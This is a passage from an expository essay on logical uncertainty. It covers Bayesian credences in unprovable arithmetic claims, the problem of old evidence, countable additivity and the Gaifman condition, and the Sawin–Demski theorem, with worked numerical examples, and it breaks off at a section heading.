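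In Christiano's example the informed reasoner eventually catches up, but extra information can also keep a reasoner behind forever, as a simple example shows. Someone reads an endless sequence of bits, numbered from 1, and starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely. On hypothesis A, all the even-numbered bits are 0 and each odd-numbered bit is a fair coin toss. On hypothesis B, all the odd-numbered bits are 0 and each even-numbered bit is a fair coin toss. The universal claim "all even bits are 0" starts with a credence of 1/2, all of it from A, since under B an endless run of coin tosses has probability 0 of giving only zeros.

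Suppose that every bit is 0. The first bit was certain to be 0 under B but had probability 1/2 of being 0 under A, so the credence in the claim falls to 1/3. The second bit was certain to be 0 under A but had probability 1/2 of being 0 under B, so the credence returns to 1/2. The third bit lowers it to 1/3 again, and the credence keeps alternating for as long as the zeros continue, even though every even-numbered bit confirms the claim.

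A reasoner with the same starting credences who sees only the even bits does much better, reaching a credence of about 0.999 in the claim after ten zeros. The other reasoner sees the odd bits as well. The odd zeros are evidence for B, so it makes no mistake in conditioning on them. Its failure to converge is compatible with the standard theorems on Bayesian learning, which guarantee convergence to the truth except on a set of sequences to which the reasoner assigns total probability 0. The sequence of all zeros is such an exception because it has probability 0 on both hypotheses.

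### The problem of old evidence

Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that the paradox of ignorance is closely related to the problem of old evidence, and perhaps identical to it. Old evidence is a fact that a reasoner already knows with certainty, so conditioning on it cannot support any theory. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that scientists nevertheless argue from such facts all the time. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and Newton's theory could not account for the full shift. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it, and physicists found the argument very powerful. But if e is the shift and T is general relativity, P(e) was already 1 in 1915, so P(T | e) = P(T).

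Even if a reasoner has a little doubt about e, conditioning on e barely raises their credence in T. For example, if T entails e and P(e) is 0.99, conditioning on e raises a credence of 0.1 in T to only 0.101.

A natural reply is to use the credence the scientist would have had in e if they had not known it. This works well for a coin. Someone who has seen two heads in three tosses can still ask how probable that result was beforehand and use the answer to compare hypotheses about the coin. Glymour doubted that Mercury's orbit allows the same treatment, because scientists did not become certain of the anomaly at any single moment. Le Verrier calculated it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb obtained a substantially higher value around 1890. Both used an approximation they had not justified, and Doolittle did not confirm the result by another method until 1912. It is unclear which of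 these dates to go back to when imagining that scientists did not know of the anomaly. Ellery Eells, quoted in Eva and Hartmann's *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2020), added that knowing the evidence might once have saved the scientist's life, in which case a scientist who had not known it would be dead and have no credence in it.

In Christiano's example, the limited reasoner supplies the missing credences. Ten instances raise its credence in U from 0.1 to 0.99, which shows how strongly they support U. But this does not settle what a reasoner who has always known the ten instances should believe now. Similarly, Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that imagined ignorance may explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity today, but not why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, since he already knew about the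 orbit.

Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned something else, namely that the theory entails the shift. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered the theory, so Garber traced the problem to the assumption of omniscience. He treated "h entails e" as a separate sentence that can have a credence below 1, and required only that a reasoner who is certain of h and of the entailment is also certain of e. His numerical example gives h a credence of 0.4 and the entailment a credence of 0.4, with e certain:

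| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Learning the entailment raises the credence in h from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The main objection is that Garber showed only that such credences exist. If the four numbers were 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, h and the entailment would still each have a credence of 0.4, but learning the entailment would lower the credence in h to 0.25. Garber's condition permits this too. Richard Jeffrey proposed further conditions that guarantee a rise. One is that learning that a theory settles whether e is true does not make the theory less credible. Sprenger (2014), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that a theory's definite predictions are a good reason to investigate it, which is different from a reason to believe it.

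Garber's explanation does not apply to Christiano's puzzle. Both reasoners know from the start that "φ(n) holds for every n" entails φ(0), so the powerful one has no entailment of that kind left to learn.

Howson rejects Garber's approach because it lets a purely mathematical fact confirm a theory in physics, which he calls bizarre. That objection does not apply when the hypothesis is itself a claim about numbers. Howson instead asks how probable the evidence is on each theory, given background knowledge that excludes the evidence. Relativity predicted a shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers had measured 45, give or take 5. A shift of that size was extremely improbable on the older theory, so the evidence strongly favours relativity, regardless of when anyone learned of it. This method does not help with φ(0), because any background knowledge that includes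 PA already entails φ(0). Its probability is therefore 1 whether U is true or false, so it is not evidence for or against U.

Sprenger combines imagined ignorance with Garber's learned entailment. Let R be "T entails E", and let p be the credences of a scientist who understands the theory but does not know the full record of observations. Sprenger assumes that E is certain given T and R, that learning R does not change the probability of E if T is false, and that E is not too probable if T is true but does not entail it. Sprenger proves that under these conditions p(T | E and R) > p(T | E), so learning R raises the credence in T given E. Suppose T and R are independent, with credences of 0.2 and 0.5, and E has probability 0.1 unless T and R are both true. Then p(T | E) is 0.58 and p(T | E and R) is 0.71.

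Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, calls Sprenger's proposal "an elegant solution to the wrong problem". Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit when his confidence rose, but Sprenger's p describes someone else's beliefs.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, keep the scientist's actual credences but replace entailment with explanation. The scientist learns X, that the hypothesis H adequately explains the evidence. The scientist may be unsure of Y, that H's best competitor also adequately explains it. They impose four conditions on how the credence in H depends on whether X and Y are true. One is that H must be more credible if it alone explains the evidence than if only the competitor does. Together the conditions guarantee that learning X raises the credence in H.

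Eva and Hartmann object that the conditions still permit an absurd result. For example, the credence in H could be 0.9 if both hypotheses explain the evidence, 0.5 if only H does, 0.1 if only the competitor does and 0.2 if neither does. These numbers meet all four conditions. If the scientist is 70 per cent confident that both explain the evidence and divides the rest equally among the other three cases, the overall credence in H is 0.71. Learning that only H explains the evidence would then lower it to 0.5. Kinney (2019) argues more broadly, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, that Sprenger's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's are both "either unsound or under-motivated".

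Eva and Hartmann's own account is the easiest to apply to Christiano's powerful reasoner. They hold that old evidence supports a hypothesis when scientists become more confident that it is the only available hypothesis that explains the evidence (proposition A). A reasoner that has proved ten instances separately can look for an explanation that covers those ten but not later ones, like the theorem behind the forty primes. If it finds none, its credence in A should rise. Suppose its credence in U is 0.45 given A and 0.05 otherwise. When its credence in A rises from 0.125 to 0.5, its credence in U rises from 0.1 to 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25.

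The reasoner can therefore still learn something from the ten instances after becoming certain of them. This also fits Demski's view that unrelated explanations leave a pattern unexplained. But Eva and Hartmann do not say how much a failed search should raise the credence in A, so the amounts in this example are arbitrary.

### What free information guarantees

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 may seem to rule out any case in which more information hurts. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, states it, a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey had already proved the result in a note that appeared after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). In symbols, if e ranges over the possible results of an observation and a over the available acts, then

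Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a),

where EU is expected utility and each maximum is over the acts. The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best act for whatever result appears. It cannot be smaller, because after each result the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking.

Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if U is true costs $20. At a credence of 0.1, the limited reasoner values the ticket at $10 and declines. Now suppose it can first check φ(0) and φ(1) for free. Both hold with probability 0.325, in which case its credence rises to 0.31 and buying the ticket has an expected profit of $10.77. If either instance fails, U is false and the reasoner keeps its money. The free check is therefore worth 0.325 × $10.77 = $3.50.

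The same holds for accuracy, which Pettigrew (2024) treats alongside the practical value of evidence in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Before the check, the reasoner expects its squared error on U to be 0.09, and it expects the check to reduce this to 0.07.

These are expectations, so the reasoner may still be unlucky. If φ(0) and φ(1) hold but φ(5) fails, the check leads the reasoner to buy a worthless ticket for $20. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* stresses that the proof presupposes, among other things, that the agent will respond to the result by conditioning and that checking does not itself affect whether the available acts succeed.

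The theorem also compares two options for one reasoner with one set of credences. It has no bearing on whether a reasoner with different credences would do better, so the reversal in accuracy does not contradict it.

The theorem also doesn't cover information that takes time or other resources to get. Checking φ(10) and φ(11) is worth $3.50 to the reasoner who already knows ten instances and still has a credence of 0.1 in U, and checking φ(0) and φ(1) is worth the same amount to the limited reasoner. But if, as before, checking φ(0) takes one second and the time doubles with each instance, the limited reasoner gets its two answers in three seconds, while the better-informed reasoner waits 51 minutes.

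## Does certainty about every case require certainty about the whole?

Only premise 4 of the unfinished case analysis requires more than coherence. A reasoner who rejects it can be certain of every instance of U and still doubt U.

### Finite and countable additivity

Finite additivity is the rule that the credence that one of finitely many mutually exclusive cases is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Countable additivity, which premise 4 needs, extends this rule to an infinite list of cases. Given finite additivity, it is equivalent to requiring that the credences in a sequence of claims B_0, B_1, B_2 and so on shrink towards 0 whenever each claim entails the one before it and they cannot all be true together.

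Suppose that U is true but PA does not prove it, and that a reasoner has a credence of 0.7 in U, 0.3 in not-U and 0 in every F_n. These credences are coherent because, as before, we can get them by averaging two complete and consistent extensions of PA, with a weight of 0.7 on one that contains U and 0.3 on one that contains not-U. Neither extension contains any F_n, because PA refutes each of them.

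The reasoner assigns the 0.3 to nonstandard models, so it in effect has a credence of 0.3 in "there is a counterexample, but it is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on". No single sentence of arithmetic expresses that opinion, since sentences are finite. The opinion consists of a credence of 0.3 in not-U together with a credence of 0 in each F_n.

Hutter and colleagues describe a small structure where this happens. It contains the ordinary numbers and a second chain of objects that is endless in both directions. Each object has a successor, but the structure has no addition or multiplication. A property B holds of every object except one member of the second chain. A reasoner that puts all its credence on this structure has credence 1 in B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on for every other ordinary number, but credence 0 in "B holds of everything".

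The reasoner with the 0.3 violates countable additivity if the possibilities are ordinary numbers, but over models of PA no coherent reasoner can violate it. Hutter and colleagues derive this from the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it has one. If no model satisfies every sentence in an ever-stronger series, then some sentence in the series has no model, so the credences reach 0 after finitely many steps. Mercier and colleagues remark that the philosophical debate about additivity is irrelevant to credences in sentences, because the language has no infinite "or". That is right about the axioms, but the debate becomes relevant once the reasoner intends its sentences to be about only 0, 1, 2 and so on, which the Gaifman condition expresses in the theory.

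The condition must cover only the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, not every expression that names a number. Suppose the language also has a term t for "the smallest counterexample, or 0 if there is none". Then φ(t) is true exactly when U is, so the reasoner's credence in φ(t) is 0.7. Once t appears in the list of names, the credence that φ holds of everything listed so far drops to 0.7, the same as the credence in U, and stays there. The reasoner now passes the test for U although its opinions have not changed. Hutter and colleagues found that a description operator, which forms names like "the one object such that …", causes this problem in their system. With the operator, even an endless run of confirming instances need not make a reasoner confident in a general claim about the natural numbers.

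### An infinite book of bets

The usual argument for the probability axioms is that violating them exposes a reasoner to a Dutch book, and a similar argument exists for countable additivity. Let every ticket pay 1 if the claim on it is true. The reasoner with a credence of 0.3 in not-U should be willing to buy a ticket on not-U for 0.3. It should also be willing to sell a ticket on F_0 for 0, another on F_1 for 0, and so on, since it is certain that none of them will pay. Suppose that it does all of this:

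| Outcome | Price paid | Received on not-U | Paid out on the F_n | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U is true | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| The first counterexample is an ordinary number | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |

The reasoner loses 0.3 either way, but the loss is certain only if it sells all the tickets. If it sells only those for F_0 to F_N, the first counterexample could also be larger than N. In that case the ticket on not-U pays 1, the reasoner owes nothing on the tickets it sold, and it gains 0.7. Its credence in this outcome is 0.3 for every N, so its expected profit is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The reasoner therefore considers every finite part of the book fair, and none of them guarantees a loss.

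The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who based the theory of probability on betting, defined coherence using only finite sets of bets. A person who finds each of two bets fair should also find the pair fair. To extend this to infinitely many bets, one must assume that the fair price of an infinite package is the sum of the prices of its parts. That assumption is countable additivity expressed in money, so a guaranteed loss on infinitely many bets is not an independent argument for countable additivity.

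De Finetti also gave an example, recounted in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, in which the assumption seems false. A lottery has one ticket for every natural number, and all are equally likely to win. If each ticket had the same positive probability, the probabilities would add up to infinity, so each must have probability 0, even though some ticket is certain to win. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery and forces anyone who thinks about it to favour some tickets over others. De Finetti thought it unreasonable for a theory of belief to prohibit an opinion that people can apparently hold.

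On the assumption that U is false, the reasoner's credences follow the same pattern as the lottery, with 0 for each F_n and 1 for "there is a first counterexample", but the reasons for the zeros differ. Ticket 7 has probability 0 in the lottery because it has infinitely many equal rivals, and it may still win. The reasoner has credence 0 in F_7 because it has proved φ(7). The reasoner is like someone who has seen every numbered ticket torn up and still expects a winner. That expectation makes sense only if a ticket without an ordinary number could win, so the lottery lends little support to a reasoner who is talking about the ordinary numbers.

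The infinite book also has a practical difficulty. If U is true and no accepted theory proves it, nobody will ever be in a position to declare that the ticket on not-U has lost. Even after 10¹⁰⁰ instances, the reasoner still values the ticket at the 0.3 it paid, so its accounts never show a loss. But anyone who looks at the whole book, and agrees that only an ordinary counterexample can make U false, can see that the reasoner has paid 0.3 for a ticket whose only possible payout it has already given away. The book therefore reveals a loss, though it does not prove that the reasoner is irrational.

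### What the Gaifman condition makes possible

In *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, Gaifman (1964) introduced what is now called the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the credence in "for every n, φ(n)" is the limit of the credences in "φ(0) and … and φ(n)", and the credence in "there is an n such that φ(n)" is the limit of the credences in "φ(0) or … or φ(n)". Credences in sentences without quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") therefore determine the credences in all other sentences. A claim of the form "for every m there is an n" requires two nested limits, and claims with more alternating quantifiers require more.

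Hutter and colleagues show what this contributes to learning. Since U entails each of its instances, conditioning on the first ones gives

P(U | φ holds up to n) = P(U) / P(φ holds up to n).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 only if the denominator shrinks to P(U) and P(U) is not 0. So a reasoner can become certain of a general claim by seeing more and more cases if and only if it starts with nonzero credence in the claim and satisfies the Gaifman condition for it.

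Suppose that ravens are numbered, that nobody can deduce a raven's colour, and that a reasoner gives the claim "all ravens are black" a credence of 0.1. It spreads 0.6 over the numbers at which the first exception might occur, with 0.3 on raven 0, 0.15 on raven 1 and so on. It gives the remaining 0.3 to the possibility that there is an exception, but not at any of these numbers. Observing black ravens gradually rules out the possibilities that share the 0.6, but never the one given 0.3. The credence in the claim therefore rises towards 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and never exceeds it.

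The other requirement, a nonzero initial credence in the claim, is just as easy to miss. A reasoner who treats ravens as independent tosses of a fair coin has a credence of (1/2)^n that the first n are all black. Its credence that all ravens are black cannot exceed (1/2)^n for any n, so it is 0. After seeing a million black ravens, the reasoner is still certain that a non-black one exists, and still gives the next raven only an even chance of being black. Hutter and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing starting credences has to decide how much credence to give general claims, even if they only want to predict the next case.

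Credences that meet both requirements exist. Hutter and colleagues construct them using only structures in which every false general claim has a named counterexample. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one such structure and choose, for each sentence, one structure in which it is true. They then give the chosen structures weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with 1/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th. The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list has a positive credence. The Gaifman condition also holds, because every false general claim in a chosen structure has a named counterexample. The list is difficult to make because no program can decide which sentences belong on it.

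The resulting credences about ravens can be as uncertain as one likes, because the chosen structures may differ in which ravens are black. But if the structures all consist of the ordinary numbers, any statement of pure arithmetic, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the same truth value in all of them, so averaging over them gives it a credence of either 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues' theorem that credences satisfying the Gaifman condition coincide with arithmetical truth already implies this.

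Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accept this outcome. They fix the truths of arithmetic from the start and reserve uncertainty for additional, empirical predicates such as "raven n is black". Mercier and colleagues explain that Gaifman and Snir knew no formula of arithmetic could define such credences in full, so they called a prior definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 7 is not". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this discards the arithmetic that was supposed to make the language rich. The remedy does not help with the present puzzle, because U contains no empirical predicate and the prior therefore gives it its truth value.

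A compromise is to assign credences only to sentences in which "for every" and "there is" alternate at most a fixed number of times. PA can define truth for these sentences, though not for all sentences at once, so credences over them can be definable. Computable credences, however, must be restricted further, to sentences whose quantifiers have fixed limits, as in "for every n below 1,000". A computer can settle all of these by checking cases, but they do not include U.

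Without the Gaifman condition, a program can at least approximate coherent credences, but its estimates carry no guarantee of accuracy. No program can print lower bounds that rise towards each credence. If one could, running it on the negation of φ would give lower bounds on P(not φ), and subtracting these from 1 would give upper bounds on P(φ). The two sets of bounds would converge on P(φ), so the program would compute coherent credences to any desired accuracy, which Mercier and colleagues prove impossible. An approximating program must therefore be able to revise its estimates both up and down, without signalling when it has finished.

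### Must a computer's credences be countably additive?

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that bounded agents need countable additivity. The argument rests on a theorem that no program can compute a probability that is only finitely additive if the program receives each set of possibilities as an endless list of facts about that set. If "ought" implies "can", such a probability cannot be a standard for humans or computers.

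De Finetti's lottery shows how the proof works. A program for it would have to output 1 for the set of all tickets and 0 for any finite set. Given the set of all tickets, it reads "contains ticket 0", "contains ticket 1", "contains ticket 2" and so on. Since the list never ends, the program must give a first estimate after finitely many entries, say a thousand, and that estimate must be less than 1/2 away from the right answer. But the list for the set of just the first thousand tickets begins with the same thousand entries. The program will give the same estimate for both sets, so it is wrong about one of them. A computable probability must change little when its input changes only far down the list, and this kind of continuity implies countable additivity.

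The argument does not apply to credences in sentences, because a sentence is finite and a program can read all of it before answering. The lottery also becomes computable if it is restricted to sets with finite descriptions. For example, if every set contains either finitely many tickets or all but finitely many, each can be described by its type and a list of its members or exceptions. A program that outputs 0 for the first type and 1 for the second computes a probability that is finitely but not countably additive. The theorem therefore depends on how the program receives its input, as well as on the probability being computed by a program.

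Also, the conclusion is only that credences must be countably additive if they are both coherent and computable. No credences over the sentences of arithmetic are both, so the argument gives a computer no reason to accept premise 4 for U.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Sawin and Demski's theorem concerns the weaker goal mentioned earlier, in which a computer approaches certainty in each true universal claim but may remain unsure of everything more complicated.

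Let P_n(χ) be the credence that a program gives to the sentence χ after n steps. Suppose that these credences converge to a coherent P, and that P gives 1 to every true universal claim. Choose any small positive number ε, such as 0.01. Then some true Π2 sentence ψ has P(ψ) ≤ ε. The proof uses the coding that Gödel used to build a sentence about its own provability:

1. Let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "for every m there is an n larger than m such that P_n(ψ) < ε". In other words, ψ is true if and only if the program's credence in ψ falls below ε infinitely often. A computer can check whether P_n(ψ) < ε for any given n, so ψ is a Π2 sentence.
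2. Suppose ψ is false. Then after some step m the credence never again falls below ε. Let V_m be the claim that P_n(ψ) ≥ ε for every n larger than m. It is a true universal claim, so P(V_m) = 1.
3. PA proves that V_m and ψ cannot both be true. Since P is coherent, P(ψ) = 0.
4. But V_m is true, so P_n(ψ) stays at or above ε from step m onwards, and its limit P(ψ) is at least ε. This contradicts step 3.
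5. So ψ is true. The credence in it falls below ε infinitely often, and its limit is therefore at most ε.

The requirement removed this doubt from universal claims, but it has reappeared one level higher. ψ is equivalent to "for every m, V_m is false". Each V_m is false, and running the program until the credence drops below ε gives a proof of this in PA. The reasoner is therefore certain that each individual V_m is false, but its credence in ψ is at most 0.01, which is much worse than the earlier reasoner's credence of 0.7 in U.

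The abstract that MIRI published does not list its "plausible coherence properties", but it does describe the Π2 sentences in question as short. ψ is short in the relevant sense because it contains only ε, the text of the program and some fixed machinery. The proof needs very little coherence, since step 3 uses only the rule that credences in two incompatible sentences cannot sum to more than 1 in the limit. The credences in ψ do not have to converge. If they don't, the same steps show that the program's credence in a true sentence falls below ε again and again.

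These weaker assumptions matter because the full ones cannot all hold. A variation on the proof shows this with a sentence θ defined in terms of upper and lower limits on its own credence. For each m, let the ceiling C_m be the universal claim that P_n(θ) ≤ 2/3 for every n > m, and let the floor D_m be the universal claim that P_n(θ) ≥ 1/3 for every n > m. Let θ be equivalent to "for some m, C_m is true and no D_k with k < m is true".

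If the credences in θ converge, their limit is below 2/3 or above 1/3, so some ceiling or some floor is true. Let m be the smallest number for which C_m or D_m is true. There are two possibilities:

- **C_m is true.** The reasoner is certain of C_m, and PA refutes every earlier floor. Together these facts entail θ, so P(θ) = 1. But C_m keeps the limit at or below 2/3.
- **C_m is false and D_m is true.** The reasoner is certain of D_m, and PA refutes every ceiling up to and including C_m. Any true ceiling must come later, after the floor D_m, so θ is false and P(θ) = 0. But D_m keeps the limit at or above 1/3.

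Both possibilities lead to a contradiction. So if a program's credences converge to coherent ones on every sentence, they must leave some true universal claim with a credence below 1, even though the reasoner is certain of each of its instances. Tarski's theorem already implied that such a reasoner violates the Gaifman condition somewhere. The argument about θ shows that a violation occurs among the simplest general claims, those of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture. We must therefore reject premise 4 for these reasoners.

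### Demski's first-order prior

Demski proposed a prior of this kind in 2012, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes as coherent and computably approximable. It comes from an imaginary process that builds a theory at random. The process starts with some axioms, such as those of PA, and draws sentences one at a time, with shorter sentences more likely. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with everything kept so far and discards the rest. Every sentence is eventually drawn, and the theory either accepts it or already refutes it, so after infinitely many draws the theory is complete and consistent. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the final theory contains it.

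A program can approximate the prior by searching for contradictions, even though no program can test for consistency. It keeps each sentence provisionally, searches further at each step, and undoes a choice when a contradiction appears. The earliest choice settles after finitely many corrections, then the next one, and so on. The program cannot confirm that a choice has settled, so its estimates come without error bounds.

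Suppose that PA does not prove U, and that the chance of drawing not-U first is 1 in 10,000. Not-U is then consistent with PA, so whenever the process draws it first, the final theory contains it. The credence in U is therefore at most 0.9999. Checking more instances does not raise this limit, because every instance of U that anyone could check is consistent with "there is a counterexample". If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA does not prove it, the credence in it stays at or below a fixed limit less than 1, however many even numbers turn out to be sums of two primes.

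A later version by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a co-author draws Turing machines (idealised computer programs) instead of single sentences. Each machine can print an endless list of sentences, so one draw can add infinitely many at once. This version still leaves some doubt about U, because the process has a positive chance of first drawing a machine that prints only not-U.

Whether the reserve is a fault depends on what the reasoner is supposed to know. A reasoner who knows only the axioms of PA has no grounds for ruling out a counterexample beyond the ordinary numbers. Someone who means the ordinary numbers knows there are no such counterexamples, but the prior does not reflect that knowledge.

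Sawin and Demski's theorem and the argument about θ together imply that a reasoner must give up one of three things. One is certainty about some true universal claims. Demski's prior lacks this certainty, as do logical inductors, which are computable reasoners whose credences no efficient trader can exploit without limit. The loss may be small, since the bound in the example allows a credence as high as 0.9999, but the construction does not guarantee that the credence in a true claim comes close to its bound.

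Coherent credences that satisfy the Gaifman condition also cannot be computed, even in the limit. Hutter and colleagues accept this for their ideal priors and leave the search for reasonable approximations to future work. But by the argument about θ, a computable approximation that converges on every sentence to a coherent limit cannot converge to credences that satisfy the Gaifman condition. It can approximate them only for some sentences.

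The last is full coherence. At the 2013 workshop where Sawin proved the theorem, one participant suggested building random theories from universal claims alone. The resulting theories may leave more complicated sentences undecided, so the credences in such a sentence and its negation can sum to less than 1. A low credence in the true sentence ψ would no longer require a high credence that ψ is false. The reasoner could be certain of every true universal claim while giving low credence to both some Π2 sentences and their negations.

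## What confidence in an unprovable truth amounts to

The probability axioms allow a reasoner who violates the Gaifman condition to have a credence of 0.99 in a universal claim U that PA does not prove. A critic may still object that mathematical belief should be based only on proof, that nobody could win a bet on such a claim, and that PA is as compatible with the denial of U as with U. If these objections are right, there seems to be no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.5 or 0.01.

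### Proof as the only standard

A demand for proof does not specify which axioms the proof may use. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), but set theory can. Allowing proofs from any axioms would set no standard, since a theory with U as an axiom proves U in one line. Someone who allows only proofs from PA needs a reason for accepting PA, and that reason cannot be another proof in PA. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) notes that philosophers now widely accept that explanatory and practical considerations can help to justify axioms. If such considerations can support the axioms of PA, they may also support Con(PA).

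The demand also confuses credence with certainty. Brauer calls a claim mathematically certain when there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it, and observes that a probabilistic test can make it very likely that a number is prime without making it mathematically certain. In the Miller–Rabin test, for example, a composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a trillion. Someone who counted only proofs as evidence would have to ignore this result. A journal may reasonably require a proof before publishing a theorem, but that requirement doesn't justify keeping one's credence at 0.5 until then.

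### A bet that can be lost but not won

Suppose someone pays $0.90 for a ticket that is worth $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The ticket becomes worthless if anyone finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It pays out only if someone proves the conjecture, because no number of successful checks would establish that it is true. If the conjecture is true but nobody ever proves it, the buyer will never collect the $1.

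A fair price depends on what triggers the payment. Take a reasoner who trusts PA and has credences of 0.6 that PA proves the conjecture, 0.1 that PA refutes it and 0.3 that it is independent. Since an independent universal claim is true, this reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture. If we ignore delay and assume that people eventually find every proof and counterexample, its prices are:

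| The ticket pays $1 if | Fair price |
|---|---|
| the conjecture is true, whether or not anyone can tell | $0.90 |
| someone proves the conjecture in PA | $0.60 |
| someone finds a counterexample | $0.10 |

The last two prices add up to only $0.70 because they are credences in "PA proves the conjecture" and "PA refutes the conjecture", and the remaining 0.3 is the credence that PA does neither. Credences in the conjecture itself and its negation would be incoherent if they added up to 0.7. The difference between credence in a statement and credence that PA proves it is even greater for Con(PA). PA proves Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent, so a ticket that pays on such a proof is worth no more than one's credence that PA is inconsistent.

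The reasoner can still stake money on its full credence of 0.9 by selling a ticket for $0.10 that pays $1 if someone finds a counterexample. It gains $0.10 if the conjecture is true and loses $0.90 if the conjecture is false, just as if it had bought the first ticket for $0.90. The buyer pays the $0.10 at the start, so nobody has to certify that the conjecture is true.

Delay makes these prices harder to interpret. At 5 per cent annual interest, a dollar due in fifty years is worth about 9 cents today. A seller with little confidence in the conjecture may therefore still accept a low price, since any counterexample would take a long time to find.

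The earlier reasoner has a credence of 0.3 in not-U and 0 in every F_n, so it is certain that the first N checks will find no counterexample, however large N is. A ticket that pays a dollar on discovery of a counterexample is therefore worth at most 0.3 times the present value of a dollar due after N checks. This bound shrinks to 0 as N grows, so the reasoner will pay nothing for the ticket, just like someone who is certain of U. Its doubt affects only the price of tickets that pay if not-U is true, whether or not anyone finds a counterexample. If credences mean nothing apart from bets that someone can settle, this counts more against the reasoner's doubt than against confidence in U.

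### What follows if the axioms leave a claim open

The critic's remaining point was that PA is as compatible with the denial of U as with U. For universal claims, this point undermines itself, because PA refutes every false one. PA can prove this fact about itself, which gives a lower bound on the credence in U:

1. If U is false, PA refutes it.
2. So if PA does not refute U, U is true.
3. A coherent reasoner has credence 1 in step 2, because PA proves it. Therefore P(U) ≥ P(PA does not refute U).
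4. PA refutes no independent sentence. Therefore P(U) ≥ P(U is independent of PA).

Someone with a credence of 0.3 in "Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA" must give the conjecture itself at least 0.3. Suppose they give it only 0.2. They should be willing to buy a $1 ticket on independence for $0.30 and sell a $1 ticket on the conjecture for $0.20, which costs them $0.10 at the start:

| Outcome | Received | Paid out | Net, with the initial $0.10 |
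|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and therefore true | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| True, and PA decides it | 0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| False | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |

This argument needs only two bets to guarantee the loss, whereas the argument for countable additivity needed infinitely many. It also rules out an opinion that might sound reasonable, that Goldbach's conjecture is probably false and probably independent.

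A reasoner's credence in U, P(U), can exceed their credence that PA does not refute U only if they think U might be true even though PA refutes it. PA would then prove a false statement of the form "there is an n such that C(n)", where C is a checkable condition. The two credences are equal for anyone who rules this out.

The appeal to compatibility is even weaker for Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA is compatible with the denial of Con(PA) exactly when PA is consistent, so anyone who cites this compatibility as a reason for doubt has already asserted Con(PA). The independence of Con(PA) also requires that PA prove no false statements of the form "there is an n such that C(n)", a stronger condition that Cheng (2026) calls 1-consistency in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*. A reasoner may therefore have a credence of 0.99 in Con(PA) and 0.98 in its independence, but not the reverse.

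### Where independence settles nothing

The lower bound does not extend to Π2 sentences. The twin prime conjecture is that for every m there is a prime p larger than m such that p + 2 is also prime. If it is false, there is a last such pair, but a search for later pairs runs forever without showing that there are none. To refute the conjecture, PA would have to prove the universal claim W that no pair occurs beyond a certain number. W might be true but unprovable in PA, so step 1 of the derivation fails.

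Some independent Π2 sentences are true and others are false. The sentence "for every m there is an n larger than m that codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" has the same form as the twin prime conjecture. It is equivalent to the negation of Con(PA), because adding useless lines to one proof of 0 = 1 gives longer and longer proofs. It is therefore false if PA is consistent, and independent if PA is also 1-consistent. The Paris–Harrington principle, a strengthened theorem about colourings of finite sets, is an independent Π2 sentence that is provable in set theory.

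A reasoner can have a credence of 0.3 that the twin prime conjecture is independent of PA and a credence of only 0.1 that it is true. For example, they could give 0.25 to "independent and false", 0.05 to "independent and true", 0.05 to "PA proves it" and 0.65 to "PA refutes it".

A similar bound holds for a stronger theory, PA with every true universal claim added as an axiom. If the twin prime conjecture is false, W is one of the new axioms and the theory refutes the conjecture. So if the theory does not refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But no machine can list the new axioms, so it is hard to see how anyone could judge which statements the theory can neither prove nor refute.

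### Grounds for believing Con(PA)

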